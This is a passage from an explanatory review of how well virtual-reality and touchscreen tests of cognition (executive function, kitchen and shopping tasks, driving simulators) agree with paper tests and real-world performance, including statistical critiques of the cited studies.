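| Inhibition | 2 | 0.282 | 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 8% |

Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between tasks or rules. The usual paper measure was part B of the Trail Making Test, in which a person connects circles in an order that alternates between numbers and letters. Part A, which has only numbers, was a common measure of attention. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the order of the three abilities in the table may be due to chance. The inhibition result comes from two studies.

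About 75% of the variation in results across the nine studies reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, and for attention the figure was 90%. A clinician therefore can't assume that any particular virtual test correlates at 0.43 with paper tests.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies used for comparison. Lee, Kim and Park write that every outcome measure was a paper-and-pencil test, but their table lists a questionnaire about everyday behaviour for both studies of EPELI, the virtual chores task for children. At the other extreme, a virtual test for people with cancer included part B of the Trail Making Test, and its developers compared it with part B on paper. An average of such different comparisons is hard to interpret.

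There were also signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with strong correlations are more likely to be published. The signs disappeared when Lee, Kim and Park removed four studies with a high or unclear risk of bias in how they recruited people. They suggest that these weaker studies may have inflated the overall correlation. If so, removing them should have lowered the pooled r, but it rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45. A test for publication bias is also unlikely to detect any in the five remaining studies. The true average could well be below 0.43.

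Half of the eight virtual tests in the meta-analysis were adaptations of existing tests, and half were lifelike scenarios set in places such as a kitchen or home. Lee, Kim and Park found no detectable difference between the two groups in how well they agreed with paper tests (p = 0.55), although one would expect the adaptations to agree better because they are often nearly the same task. Nine studies provide very little evidence about this difference. If the studies split about evenly between the groups, the width of the overall confidence interval implies a margin of error of roughly 0.34 in z for the difference. If lifelike scenarios really correlated with paper tests at 0.28 and adaptations at 0.55, a comparison this imprecise would miss the difference about half the time.

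### The VR-EAL validation study

Kourtesis and colleagues validated VR-EAL, the headset test with a continuous story of daily tasks, on 41 people, 18 of them gamers. Everyone attended one virtual session and one paper session. Scores on the virtual tasks correlated with scores on the matching paper tests, and the virtual session was shorter.

The planning task had a correlation of 0.80 with its paper counterpart, which means the two shared 64% of their variation. Kirkham and colleagues consider the study a good example because it specified which paper test each virtual task should match. Researchers who correlate every virtual task with every paper test will find some matches by chance. The study also found no relation between gaming experience and VR-EAL scores, which suggests that the controls did not put non-gamers at a disadvantage, at least among young adults.

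The two planning tasks are similar, which makes the correlation of 0.80 less impressive. In VR-EAL, the person draws a route around a city on a three-dimensional board. In Key Search, the paper test, the person draws the path they would walk to find keys lost in a field. Key Search comes from the same battery as the Modified Six Elements Test, the lifelike paper test that predicted daily activities worse than traditional tests in the study by Suchy and colleagues. Several of the other paper tests used to validate VR-EAL also imitate everyday tasks. Agreement with them supports the claim that VR-EAL measures what lifelike paper tests measure, but those tests need separate evidence that they predict how people function in daily life.

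The sample was also healthy, with an average age of 29, so the correlations may not hold for older people with suspected dementia.

### Telling patients from healthy people

Researchers also check whether patients do worse than healthy people on a virtual test. Neguț, Matu and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual reality measures in neuropsychological assessment*, pooled 18 such comparisons with 668 participants, leaving out tests on ordinary computer screens. Healthy people did better by 0.95 standard deviations on average, a large effect by convention. The difference was 0.77 for executive functions, based on 13 studies.

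Even so, Neguț and colleagues estimate that the two groups' scores overlapped by 45%, and cite a recommendation that a diagnostic marker should have an overlap below 5%. They conclude that virtual tests are only moderately sensitive.

A rough calculation shows what this means in a clinic. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies about 68% of each group correctly. If 20 of every 100 people tested have the condition, the test would flag about 14 of them and about 25 of the 80 without it, so most of the people flagged would not have the condition.

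For ADHD, which is often studied with the virtual classroom, Neguț and colleagues found a difference of 0.90, in agreement with the small classroom studies. Across all conditions, however, virtual tests without distractions separated patients from healthy people better than tests with them (0.94 against 0.73). This challenges the reasoning behind the virtual classroom, where distractions such as passing buses and dropped books are supposed to reveal problems that a quiet test would miss. Distractions may make the task harder for everyone. But the comparison is between studies that used different tasks, and settling the question would require an experiment that tests the same children with and without distractions.

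A newer meta-analysis, *Immersive Virtual Reality in Neuropsychological Assessment of Acquired Brain Injury* (Cavallo and colleagues, 2026), covers 17 studies that compared healthy people with patients whose brains were damaged after birth, such as by a stroke or a blow to the head. The patients did worse in every area. The gap was widest on visuospatial tasks, which involve judging where things are, but those results varied a lot between studies. Results for executive functions were more consistent, and few studies tested memory. Distractions made no significant difference. Error counts separated the groups better than other scores did, perhaps because clumsiness with a controller slows healthy people too. Neguț and colleagues had found no such advantage for errors.

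Paper tests also separate patients from healthy people. Neguț and colleagues compared their results for virtual tests with earlier meta-analyses of established tests and judged the two kinds about equally sensitive. In schizophrenia, the difference between patients and healthy people was 0.78 on virtual tests and 0.55 to 1.41 on established tests of executive functions. Virtual tests looked more sensitive to brain injury, with a difference of 0.90 compared with 0.15 to 0.48 on established tests of executive functions. But at least one of the earlier meta-analyses covered only mild injuries, so the patients may not have been comparable.

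Unequal experience with computers could also account for part of the gap between patients and healthy people. Kirkham and colleagues describe a study of VStore, a virtual shop, in which familiarity with technology explained between 10% and 42% of the variation in three of the scores.

### Reliability, norms and everyday outcomes

A clinician who wants to use a virtual test needs to know whether its scores are stable, what counts as a normal score and how scores relate to daily life. Published studies seldom provide all of this. Of the 19 studies of headset tests that Kirkham and colleagues reviewed, only the VR-EAL study assessed reliability. It reported an internal consistency (how well the parts of a test agree with each other) of 0.79 for the whole battery, but gave no separate figure for each ability. None of the 19 retested people to see whether their scores held steady. Only one compared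 scores with a measure of real-life functioning, and three reported no validation.

Four of the studies reported only their statistically significant correlations. In one, participants did tasks in an outer-space game, and 10 of 36 possible correlations with established tests were significant, compared with about two expected by chance. But some of the 10 were between tasks meant to measure different abilities. For example, a card-sorting test of flexibility correlated with game tasks for attention and inhibition.

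Unreliable scores may have lowered the pooled correlation of 0.43. In standard test theory, dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates what it would be without measurement error. That estimate would be about 0.48 if both tests had a reliability of 0.9, and about 0.61 if both had a reliability of 0.7.

Virtual tests also rarely had norms. In 2016, Neguț and colleagues knew of only one that had been standardised, a virtual classroom called AULA for children with ADHD. A 2023 systematic review by Pieri, Tosi and Romano found robust evidence for few virtual tools, according to Simply Psychology's summary, *Can Virtual Reality Boost Ecological Validity in Neuropsychological Testing?*

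Studies of other lifelike tests also often neglect everyday outcomes. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* examined 32 articles that said their results demonstrated the ecological validity of a new lifelike test. Only 19 based this claim on whether scores predicted how people function. The others relied on evidence such as correlations with other tests, differences between groups or participants' opinions. Most of the 19 used rating scales and small samples, and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

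### The circularity objection

Supporters of virtual tests argue that paper tests miss some everyday problems. Corti, Oprandi and colleagues, in *Virtual-Reality Performance-Based Assessment of Cognitive Functions in Adult Patients*, make this case for people with brain injuries, and *Virtual multiple errands test (VMET)* makes it for people with Parkinson's disease. Yet researchers validate the virtual tests by showing that their results agree with those of paper tests. If paper tests miss these problems, it is odd to treat agreement with them as proof that a virtual test detects the problems.

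A high correlation could mean that both tests measure the same useful ability, or that they share a fault. For example, both might give higher scores for speed when a patient's difficulty is forgetting what they set out to do. If the two tests agree nearly perfectly, the virtual test will miss nearly the same patients as the paper test.

A low correlation is just as ambiguous. Kirkham and colleagues list three explanations: the paper test may be a poor measure of executive functions, the virtual test may be a poor measure of them, or the everyday task may not depend on the executive function in question. In VStore, a virtual shop, participants had to find 12 items they had memorised and later order a hot drink. Scores on an established maze-learning test predicted performance on neither task. That result cannot show whether the shop captures something the maze test misses or doesn't measure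 executive functions. A sceptic could support the second explanation by citing the finding that familiarity with technology helped to explain the item-finding scores.

The mathematics of correlation shows how little agreement with paper tests can settle. Let v be the virtual test, p the paper test and d daily functioning. If we know how v correlates with p and how p correlates with d, the correlation between v and d must lie in this range:

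r(vd) = r(vp) × r(pd) ± √[(1 − r(vp)²) × (1 − r(pd)²)]

Kirkham and colleagues cite a study in which traditional tests accounted for 18% to 20% of the variation in everyday executive ability, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Given that figure and the pooled correlation of 0.43 between virtual and paper tests, the correlation between virtual tests and daily functioning, r(vd), could range from −0.62 to almost 1. Even with the VR-EAL planning correlation of 0.80, it could range from −0.19 to 0.89. Strongly negative values are unlikely in practice, but a virtual test that agrees with paper tests could still predict daily functioning very well or not at all.

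Kirkham and colleagues present the modest link between paper tests and everyday ability (about 18%) as a weakness of paper tests, yet Lee, Kim and Park present an equally modest link between virtual and paper tests as support for virtual tests.

### Testing for added prediction

Supporters of virtual tests have a good reply to the circularity objection. Moderate agreement with paper tests is what one would expect from a test that measures related abilities and something more. To show that the extra part is useful, researchers can predict daily functioning from paper scores alone, then add the virtual scores and see whether the prediction improves. With two tests, the share of variation in daily functioning that they jointly explain is

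R² = [r(vd)² + r(pd)² − 2 × r(vd) × r(pd) × r(vp)] / [1 − r(vp)²]

Suppose that a paper test and a virtual test each correlate at 0.44 with daily functioning, so that either one alone explains about 19% of the variation. If they correlate at 0.43 with each other, together they explain about 27%, eight percentage points more than the paper test alone. If they correlate at 0.80 with each other, together they explain less than 22%, and a clinic might reasonably decide not to use the headset. The virtual test with the 0.43 correlation has weaker concurrent validity but is the more useful addition. However, if its correlation with daily functioning were only 0.19, it would add nothing.

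Suchy and colleagues ran this kind of analysis with the Modified Six Elements Test, a lifelike test that is not virtual. It explained no variation beyond what the traditional tests explained, whereas adding the traditional tests to it explained a further 12% of the variation in tasks at home, 25% in practical tasks in the laboratory and 9% in questionnaire answers. Most of the traditional tests' links with daily activities held up when the researchers examined each test separately, so the use of four traditional tests against one lifelike test probably does not fully explain the difference. The lifelike test's link with tasks at home was also no longer statistically significant without two mildly impaired people.

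Only one of the 19 headset studies that Kirkham and colleagues reviewed included a real-life measure, and it came closest to testing whether a virtual test improves prediction beyond established tests. Healthy people and people with mood or psychotic disorders planned and cooked a meal in a virtual kitchen. For 68 participants, the overall kitchen score correlated at 0.44 with a test of practical everyday skills, while the overall score on established tests correlated at 0.52. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that the kitchen test was better. Established tests also correlated more strongly with a measure of disability in daily life (0.45) than parts of the kitchen test did (0.17 to 0.30), although an overall score has an advantage over partial ones. These are separate correlations, so they don't show whether adding the kitchen score would have improved a prediction based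 on the established tests.

Results are more encouraging for spatial neglect, a condition in which people fail to notice things on one side, often after damage to the right side of the brain. In the Virtual Reality Lateralized Attention Test, they use a joystick to follow a path on an ordinary screen. *The Neuropsychological Assessment of Unilateral Spatial Neglect* reports that this test detects neglect better than paper tests do. Its scores also correlate with a rating of neglect in daily activities and with a test of everyday actions, which makes it less likely that the additional cases it detects are just false alarms. In one study, six of the 70 patients could not finish the test because they had trouble with the joystick.

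Kirkham and colleagues recommend checking virtual tests against carers' reports, observations of daily activities and follow-up over time, as well as paper tests. For a virtual parking task, they suggest having the same people park a real car in a controlled setting and scoring both attempts similarly.

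## Studies of the same kitchen and shopping tasks done virtually and for real

A virtual kitchen and a paper test can agree even if neither has much to do with cooking. A more direct check is to have the same people make the same meal on a screen and with real objects. This can test both relative validity (whether the two versions rank people the same way) and absolute validity (whether they give the same times and error counts).

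### Breakfast and lunch on a touchscreen

Kaplan, McKniff and colleagues (2026), in *The Virtual Kitchen Challenge—Version 2*, compared virtual and real kitchen tasks in older adults in Philadelphia. Of the 236 participants, 172 had healthy cognition, 48 had mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person mostly independent) and 16 had mild dementia. Their average age was 72, and nearly half were Black.

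The virtual test is non-immersive. The person sits at a laptop with a touchscreen and moves pictures of objects with one finger. Breakfast and lunch each involve 13 objects that the person needs and four distractors that they don't. The session has three stages:

1. The person practises eight gestures with the examiner's help, such as spreading jelly and wrapping cookies in foil, and then repeats them alone as quickly as possible. The time for the second attempt is the digital dexterity score.
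2. The examiner names every object, points out the distractors and coaches the person through both meals, correcting any mistakes.
3. The person makes breakfast and lunch without help and touches a quit button after each.

For the real version, which the researchers call the Real Kitchen, they set out similar-looking objects on a table and gave the same instructions. A sheet of paper served as the quit button. Half of the participants started with the virtual meals and half with the real ones. Coders who did not know the participants' diagnoses watched videos of the real meals and counted errors and how many of the 33 steps each participant completed. Errors included outright mistakes and small inefficiencies, such as reaching towards a distractor. The coders counted clumsy movements, such as spilling coffee grounds, separately.

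### Turning touches into a score

The virtual version needs no coders because the software records the total time, the number of times the person touches the screen, and the percentage of time the finger is off the screen. In earlier work with older adults, a high off-screen percentage was associated with slow planning, trouble finding objects and reaching for the wrong place. The software also records whether the person touched any distractor. Five of the 16 people with dementia did, compared with 8 of the 48 with mild impairment and fewer than 5% of the healthy group.

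To combine the first three measures, Kaplan and colleagues converted each to a z score, which is the distance from the sample's average in standard deviations, and took the mean. A higher composite means a less efficient performance. The sample averaged 197.47 seconds (standard deviation 111.57), 67.82 touches (50.59) and 48% of the time off-screen (9 percentage points). Someone who takes 309 seconds, touches the screen 118 times and spends 57% of the time off-screen therefore scores

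[(309 − 197.47) / 111.57 + (118 − 67.82) / 50.59 + (57 − 48) / 9] / 3 = (1.00 + 0.99 + 1.00) / 3 ≈ +1.0

The average composite score was −0.22 in the healthy group, 0.43 in the group with mild impairment and 1.27 in the group with dementia. A score of +1.0 would be unusual for a healthy person, at about two and a half standard deviations above that group's average. Scores varied much more in the other two groups, so +1.0 would be unremarkable in either, and a clinician could not use it to distinguish mild impairment from dementia.

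The composite has two weaknesses. Time and touches correlated at 0.83, so two of its three parts measure much the same thing. It also doesn't measure whether the person finished the meal. If someone forgets the coffee, saving 40 seconds and 15 touches, and the off-screen percentage stays the same, the composite improves by about 0.22, a third of the gap between the healthy and mildly impaired averages. Kaplan and colleagues are developing an automatic score for completed steps. It seems worth having, because *The Virtual Kitchen Challenge* (Halberstadter, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, found that among 133 older adults, those with cognitive impairment completed less of the virtual meals.

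### How well the virtual meals matched the real ones

People who were slow and inefficient on the touchscreen also tended to be slow and make errors with the real objects. The highest correlation, 0.64, was between time on the virtual meals and errors on the real ones, so these two measures shared about 41% of their variation. The composite correlated at 0.62 with real errors and 0.56 with real completion time. Its correlation with clumsy movements was only 0.27, which fits the researchers' view that the composite mostly reflects thinking rather than dexterity.

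| | Digital dexterity | Virtual time | Virtual composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real meals: time | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Real meals: errors | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Real meals: steps completed | −0.58 | −0.53 | −0.48 |
| Overall score on cognitive tests | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Daily difficulties, rated by a relative or friend | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

These correlations pool healthy and impaired people, which tends to raise them, because any two measures that separate people with dementia from healthy people will correlate. The correlations among healthy people alone may be weaker. On the other hand, participants completed an average of 32.09 of the 33 real steps. Nearly everyone was close to the maximum, so that score varied little, which limits how strongly it could correlate with anything.

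The evidence for absolute validity is weaker. The virtual meals took 197 seconds on average and the real ones 244, so a clinic could not use a time limit set for one version in the other. The true gap is probably wider, because timing started when the kitchen appeared on the screen in the virtual task but only when the person began the first step in the real one.

The composite correlated more weakly with cognitive tests than with the real meals. Its correlation was −0.42 with memory and −0.27 with executive functions. The latter is much weaker than the pooled correlation of 0.43 between virtual and paper tests of executive functions. The executive measures here were part B of the Trail Making Test and repeating digits backwards, which have little in common with kitchen tasks such as making toast.

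Kaplan and colleagues also asked participants, and someone who knew them well, to fill in three questionnaires about daily life. In their abstract, they report correlations of 0.25 to 0.43 between these and the virtual scores, but they leave out the weaker results. The composite had almost no correlation with participants' own reports of decline over the past ten years (0.07) and a correlation of 0.24 with the other person's reports. People whose thinking has declined may not notice the change, so the other person's answers are probably more reliable.

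### How much is touchscreen skill?

The most surprising result in the table above is that the digital dexterity score (first column) correlated slightly better than the composite with real completion time, completed steps, cognitive tests and daily difficulties. The score comes from a drill of eight gestures that takes about a minute and a half, and its designers meant it as a control for skill with the screen. The composite had a clearly stronger correlation only with errors.

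Adjusting for the drill shrank the differences between groups. After adjustment for age, whether people were healthy or had mild impairment explained about 12% of the remaining variation in the composite, and this fell to 5% after adjustment for dexterity as well. The differences in the composite, touches and off-screen time were still statistically significant, but the difference in completion time was not (p = 0.06). Halberstadter and colleagues also found that the difference in completion time disappeared once they adjusted for time on the basic touchscreen training.

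One possible objection is that much of the test measures how well older people use a touchscreen. Kaplan and colleagues reply that slight clumsiness is common in mild cognitive impairment and makes daily tasks harder, so removing it from the scores may remove part of what a clinician wants to detect. The drill also isn't purely physical, since the person has to work through eight different actions alone and quickly. Both points are reasonable, but if a short gesture drill predicts nearly as much as the virtual kitchen, researchers need to show what the breakfast and lunch tasks add. Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted group comparisons suggest that the meals at least help tell the groups apart. Nobody has yet reported whether adding the meals to the drill and the cognitive tests improves predictions of daily difficulties.

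### What a cut-off would do in a clinic

A clinic needs a cut-off to use a score for screening. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the cut-offs that best separated healthy participants from those with either kind of impairment. The cut-off for completion time was 163.47 seconds, with a sensitivity of 0.82 (the share of impaired people the test flags) and a specificity of 0.58 (the share of healthy people it clears).

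Imagine 100 people of whom 27 are impaired, the same proportion as in the study. The time cut-off would flag 0.82 × 27, or about 22 of the impaired people, and miss five. It would also flag 0.42 × 73, or about 31 healthy people. Of the 53 people flagged, well over half would be healthy. Other scores trade missed cases against false alarms differently:

| Score | Flag the person if the score is above | Impaired people found, of 27 | False alarms among 73 healthy people |
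|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 163.47 seconds | 22 | 31 |
| Touches | 65.5 | 16 | 16 |
| Time off-screen | 53% | 13 | 9 |
| Composite | −0.041 | 19 | 20 |
| Digital dexterity drill | 87.12 seconds | 18 | 17 |

The time score might work as a first step if the next step is cheap and harmless, such as a longer interview. But in a general practice where only 10 of 100 older patients are impaired, it would correctly flag about eight of the 10 and wrongly flag about 38 of the other 90. The score would probably be somewhat less accurate in a new group, because the researchers chose the cut-offs and measured their accuracy with the same people.

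For this screening, the researchers classified participants largely by their scores on standard cognitive tests, so a virtual score that identifies the impaired group largely reproduces the results of those tests.

### Stability between sessions

Few virtual tests have retest data, but Kaplan and colleagues had 143 people repeat the virtual meals after four to six weeks. They measured stability with a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient that falls if people's scores change order or if everyone's scores shift. The coefficient was 0.90 for the composite, 0.85 for touches, 0.81 for time and 0.70 for the off-screen percentage.

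Those figures are for the average of two sessions, which is steadier than either session alone. A clinic would normally test a person once. The reliability of a single session follows from the reliability of the average:

single session = average of two / (2 − average of two)

This gives about 0.82 for the composite, 0.74 for touches, 0.68 for time and 0.54 for the off-screen percentage. The composite is still good, but the off-screen percentage is too unsteady to use alone.

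The composite's standard deviation in the whole sample, calculated from the correlations among its three parts, is about 0.83. With a reliability of 0.82, the typical error in one person's score is 0.83 × √(1 − 0.82), or about 0.35. The person who scored +1.0 might easily have scored 0.7 or 1.3 on another day. Since the healthy and mildly impaired averages are only 0.65 apart, a small change between two visits is little cause for concern. People who returned for the second session were better educated than those who did not, so scores could be less steady in other patients.

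### Coffee and other hot drinks

The touchscreen kitchen was developed from an older test in which people used a mouse to make a virtual cup of coffee. In *Detecting Everyday Action Deficits in Alzheimer's Disease*, Allain, Foloppe and colleagues (2014) gave the older test to 24 people with Alzheimer's disease and 32 healthy older people, who also made coffee with a real machine. The patients did worse on both tasks. Performance on the virtual task predicted performance on the real one and caregivers' reports of how the patients managed daily activities. The study had no later follow-up, so "predicted" here means only a statistical association. The link with caregivers' reports is still valuable because they describe life outside the laboratory.

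Results from other virtual kitchens are mixed. *Ecologically valid virtual reality-based technologies for assessment and rehabilitation* describes a study in which 19 people with traumatic brain injury and 24 healthy people made coffee in both a virtual and a real kitchen. The injured group did worse in both settings, and scores in the virtual kitchen were related to scores in the real one. In a smaller study of a similar task, participants made more errors in the virtual kitchen than in the physical one.

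A third group of researchers had 50 stroke patients make a hot drink both for real and on a touchscreen, and compared the errors. They concluded that the virtual task posed a different challenge from the real one. This matters particularly for treatment, because if a patient's trouble with the virtual task comes from the software, practising on it may do little to help the patient make a hot drink at home.

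### Errands in real and virtual malls

Shopping tasks are harder to compare than kitchen tasks because a mall is larger and less predictable. In *Validation of the Virtual MET as an assessment tool for executive functions*, Rand, Basha Abu Rukan and colleagues (2009) had nine stroke patients, 20 young adults and 20 older adults do the Multiple Errands Test (MET) in a real shopping mall and in the camera-based virtual version. Patients did worse than healthy people in the virtual mall, and older adults did worse than younger ones.

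Total mistakes in the virtual mall and the real mall correlated at 0.70 among the patients and 0.66 among the older adults, slightly higher than most of the kitchen correlations. Patients who made more mistakes also tended to score as less independent on a questionnaire about daily tasks, with correlations of −0.76 for the real mall and −0.82 for the virtual one.

Nine patients are too few to estimate the agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval around their correlation of 0.70 runs from about 0.07 to 0.93, so the true agreement might be negligible or excellent. The interval for the 20 older adults runs from about 0.31 to 0.85. Rand and colleagues wrote that the test needed retest data before clinics could use it.

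Kafri, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *Performance in complex life situations*, built a closer copy, reproducing the layout and appearance of a small mall at an Israeli medical centre on a large screen in front of a treadmill. Seventeen young and 17 older healthy adults did the errands in both malls. In the virtual mall, they walked on the treadmill and steered with a joystick. The real mall was open for business and usually crowded.

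| | Young, virtual | Young, real | Older, virtual | Older, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (0 to 133) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Total time in minutes | 9.6 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 15.1 |
| Efficiency of route | 84% | 61% | 69% | 59% |
| Walking speed in metres per second | 0.50 | 1.23 | 0.48 | 1.18 |

Average error scores were similar in the two malls, and older adults made more errors than young ones in both, which supports relative validity for the effect of age. The similar averages are weaker evidence, because healthy people made so few errors that the scores could hardly have differed much. Kafri and colleagues also don't report how people's error scores in the two malls correlated, so we can't tell whether individuals ranked similarly in both.

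People walked less than half as fast on the treadmill, with shorter and less regular steps. This may be partly because steering and controlling the belt took attention that ordinary walking doesn't require.

People also planned better routes in the virtual mall. Kafri and colleagues suggest this was because participants could see more shops at once and no passers-by blocked their view. This bears on the argument that unpredictability helps make real errands a good test. The virtual mall had the right shops in the right places, but without the crowd it was easier to decide where to go next. A patient who plans well there might still lose track in a crowded real mall.

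### A virtual shop and a hospital cafeteria

In *A virtual shopping task for the assessment of executive functions*, Nir-Hadad, Weiss and colleagues (2017) gave a simpler shopping task, buying four items within a budget, to 19 people with stroke, aged 50 to 85, and 20 healthy people of similar age and gender. Everyone shopped both in the Virtual Interactive Shopper, which uses a motion sensor to detect arm movements, and in a hospital cafeteria. The researchers varied which came first. The healthy group finished the virtual task faster and travelled a shorter distance than the stroke group. In the cafeteria, they went over budget less often and needed less help from the cashier.

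The evidence that individuals performed alike in the virtual shop and the real cafeteria is hard to interpret. According to the review of virtual tests for brain injury, the distance stroke patients travelled in the virtual shop correlated at 0.61 with the time they took to make their first purchase in the cafeteria. Both could reflect poor planning, but they are different measures, and the researchers had many pairs to choose from because they took several measures in each setting. For the healthy group, the review cites correlations of −0.46 to −0.49 for times and errors as support, but does not make clear which virtual measure was paired with which real one. A negative correlation would be evidence against the virtual shop if it meant that people who were slow in one setting were fast in the other.

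An earlier pilot study, *Rehabilitation tools along the reality continuum*, had five stroke patients and six healthy people shop in the same software, in the cafeteria and in a mock-up of a store with physical goods. Both groups took longest in the virtual shop. The mock-up was a useful addition because it was artificial but not virtual, so if people are slow in the software and quick in the mock-up, the equipment is a likelier cause than the artificial task. With only eleven participants, the study can illustrate the method but can't establish much else.

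In these studies, people were sometimes slower and sometimes faster at the virtual task than at the real one. Shoppers took longer in the virtual shop than in the cafeteria, but older adults made the touchscreen meals faster than the real ones. Virtual times would therefore need a separate correction for each combination of task and device.

### Ten stroke patients

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Occupational Performance in Immersive Virtual and Real Environments*, used a headset to simulate a whole shopping trip. The patient has one minute to memorise a shopping list, a bus route and several locations, then takes a lift, catches the right bus, buys the goods and returns home. The first list has four items. The list then gets longer or shorter until the researchers find the longest one the patient can complete without mistakes, which they call memory capacity. On the real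 trip, which had no bus ride, patients took a lift from the rehabilitation laboratory to a hospital shop about 120 metres away, where the researchers used two of the shelves.

Twelve patients started, but one felt sick in the headset and one became exhausted on the real trip, which left ten, aged 14 to 73. Median memory capacity was 3.5 items in both settings, and median time was 604.5 seconds in the headset and 582.5 seconds on the real trip. Neither measure differed significantly between the settings (p ≥ 0.99), and the researchers suggest that patients might perform the same in virtual shopping as in real shopping.

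A high p value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference, and in a small study they are usually compatible with a large difference too. The middle half of the patients had time differences between −98.5 and +72.5 seconds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 127 seconds. With ten patients, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends about 90 seconds on either side of the estimate. If headset trips took a minute longer on average, a study of this size would fail to detect the difference about three times in four.

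To show equivalence, researchers first have to choose the largest difference they would tolerate, say 60 seconds, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies between −60 and +60 seconds. An interval that extends 90 seconds on either side of the estimate is too wide to fit. Narrowing it to 30 seconds on either side would take about 70 patients.

A clinic that wants to judge individuals needs more than equal averages. The same range means that, on a trip of about ten minutes, the virtual and real times differed by more than 98.5 seconds in one direction for about a quarter of the patients, and by more than 72.5 seconds in the other direction for another quarter. These differences nearly cancel out in the average, but a therapist testing any one of these patients would have seen a noticeably different time.

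Wei and colleagues planned their sample size around an expected correlation of 0.8 between virtual and real shopping. In their conclusion they refer to a significant correlation between the two, but they do not report it. They do report how performance in each setting correlates with other measures, including the Lawton index, a rating of how independently someone shops, cooks, telephones and handles money. Memory capacity correlated with the index at 0.81 in both settings.

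Given those two figures, the correlation between the settings could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1. For shopping time, the correlations with the index were −0.52 and −0.36, so the correlation between the settings could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.98.

The missing correlation for memory capacity was probably high. At least half of the patients had the same capacity in both settings, and its correlations with every other scale were identical. That makes sense, because in both settings the patient memorised a list for a minute and the researchers adjusted its length by the same rule. This is good evidence that a headset doesn't spoil a test of list memory. The time scores are the only evidence for the rest of the trip, and they agreed less well. Time in the headset correlated with a walking test (0.68), but time in reality did not clearly do so (0.30), although with ten patients that difference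 could be due to chance.

### When the real task is also a test

The real tasks in these studies only partly resemble everyday life. In the Real Kitchen, people used an actual toaster, but the researchers laid out everything in plain view, chose objects that looked like the pictures on the screen, and had people repeat the instructions before they began. Neither the real nor the virtual version requires people to notice that it is time for lunch, find the jam, remember what they opened the cupboard for or carry on after the phone rings, as they must at home. The correlation of 0.62 between the composite and real errors therefore measures agreement between two standardised tests with the same script.

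Coaching widens the gap between the test and everyday life, because a person making toast at home has not just practised it under an examiner's supervision. *Assessing everyday action in young adult athletes using the Virtual Kitchen Challenge* (Mis, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared the coached practice with the test itself in 81 college athletes, using an earlier version of the challenge. The athletes were faster and touched the screen less in the test than in practice. Those with better memories needed fewer touches during practice, but not during the test, presumably because by then everyone knew what to do. In the older sample, memory was still one of the composite's closest correlates.

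Hospital shops and cafeterias have the same problem. Wei and colleagues let patients explore both settings the day before, and the real trip involved only two shelves and a short walk indoors. The more a real task resembles its simulation, the more easily the two can agree, but the less we can infer from that agreement about an unfamiliar, busy supermarket. Kafri and colleagues made a harder comparison, using a crowded mall, and people's routes there differed from those in the virtual copy.

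Kaplan and colleagues describe the virtual kitchen as a measure of capacity, meaning what someone can do under standard conditions. They acknowledge a lack of direct evidence linking the mild difficulties it detects to meaningful problems in daily life, which also depends on circumstances. They compare a woman who takes one medicine and lives with her husband in a tidy home with another who takes dozens and lives alone in a cluttered one. Even if both had the same test score, only the second might be unable to manage her medicines. Neither a virtual nor a real kitchen task could reveal that difference.

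The composite's correlations with the questionnaires, which come closer to daily life, were much lower, at most 0.37, explaining about 14% of the variation. Some of the drop must come from the questionnaires themselves, since relatives forget things and see only part of the day. To find out how much, researchers would need to record what people do at home, for example with wearable sensors or brief questions during the day, as Kaplan and colleagues propose.

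A staged real task is still the right comparison for some purposes, such as when a developer wants to know whether the touchscreen itself changes how people make breakfast. Setting out matching objects on a table keeps everything except the screen much the same. But a family deciding whether a parent can safely cook alone needs to know what happens in the parent's own kitchen, when nobody has set out the ingredients.

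## Studies comparing driving simulators with driving on the road

Unlike cooking and shopping, driving has an official test. An examiner sits beside the driver, counts faults against a published standard and decides whether the person may drive. Researchers who build a driving simulator can therefore compare its results with those of the road test. They have a strong reason to do so, because a wrong decision can take away a patient's independence or return a dangerous driver to the road.

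Simulators can also present situations that an examiner cannot safely arrange. *The Drives for Driving Simulation* (Caffò, Tinella and colleagues, 2020) lists night driving, bad weather, heavy traffic and near-collisions among those that are hard to include in a road test. Researchers can give volunteers large doses of alcohol or drugs in a laboratory with medical help nearby. *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving* (Koopmans, Doll and colleagues, 2023) reports that since 2017 the United States Food and Drug Administration has accepted simulator studies for registering new drugs in some circumstances.

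The most dangerous scenes are the hardest to validate because researchers can't stage them in real traffic. *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (Groeger and Murphy, 2020) reports a simulator experiment in which a pedestrian stepped into the road two or four seconds before the car would hit them. Researchers have compared emergency braking in simulators and on closed test tracks, but most road comparisons cover ordinary driving, such as keeping to a speed or a lane. A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving well may still misrepresent how people behave in an emergency.

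### Does a more realistic simulator give more valid results?

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving on the road. The simulator achieved absolute validity (the same values as on the road) or relative validity (the same order or direction of effects) in about half of them, and neither in a third.

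Two published comparisons show how the match between simulator and road driving can vary. In *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, 16 people drove the same route twice in a simulator and twice on the road while finding their way or talking on a mobile phone. Their speeds differed between the two settings, but the distractions changed speed in the same direction in both. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* found a worse match. Truck drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times a minute on the road, so the simulator made them seem much less steady than they were.

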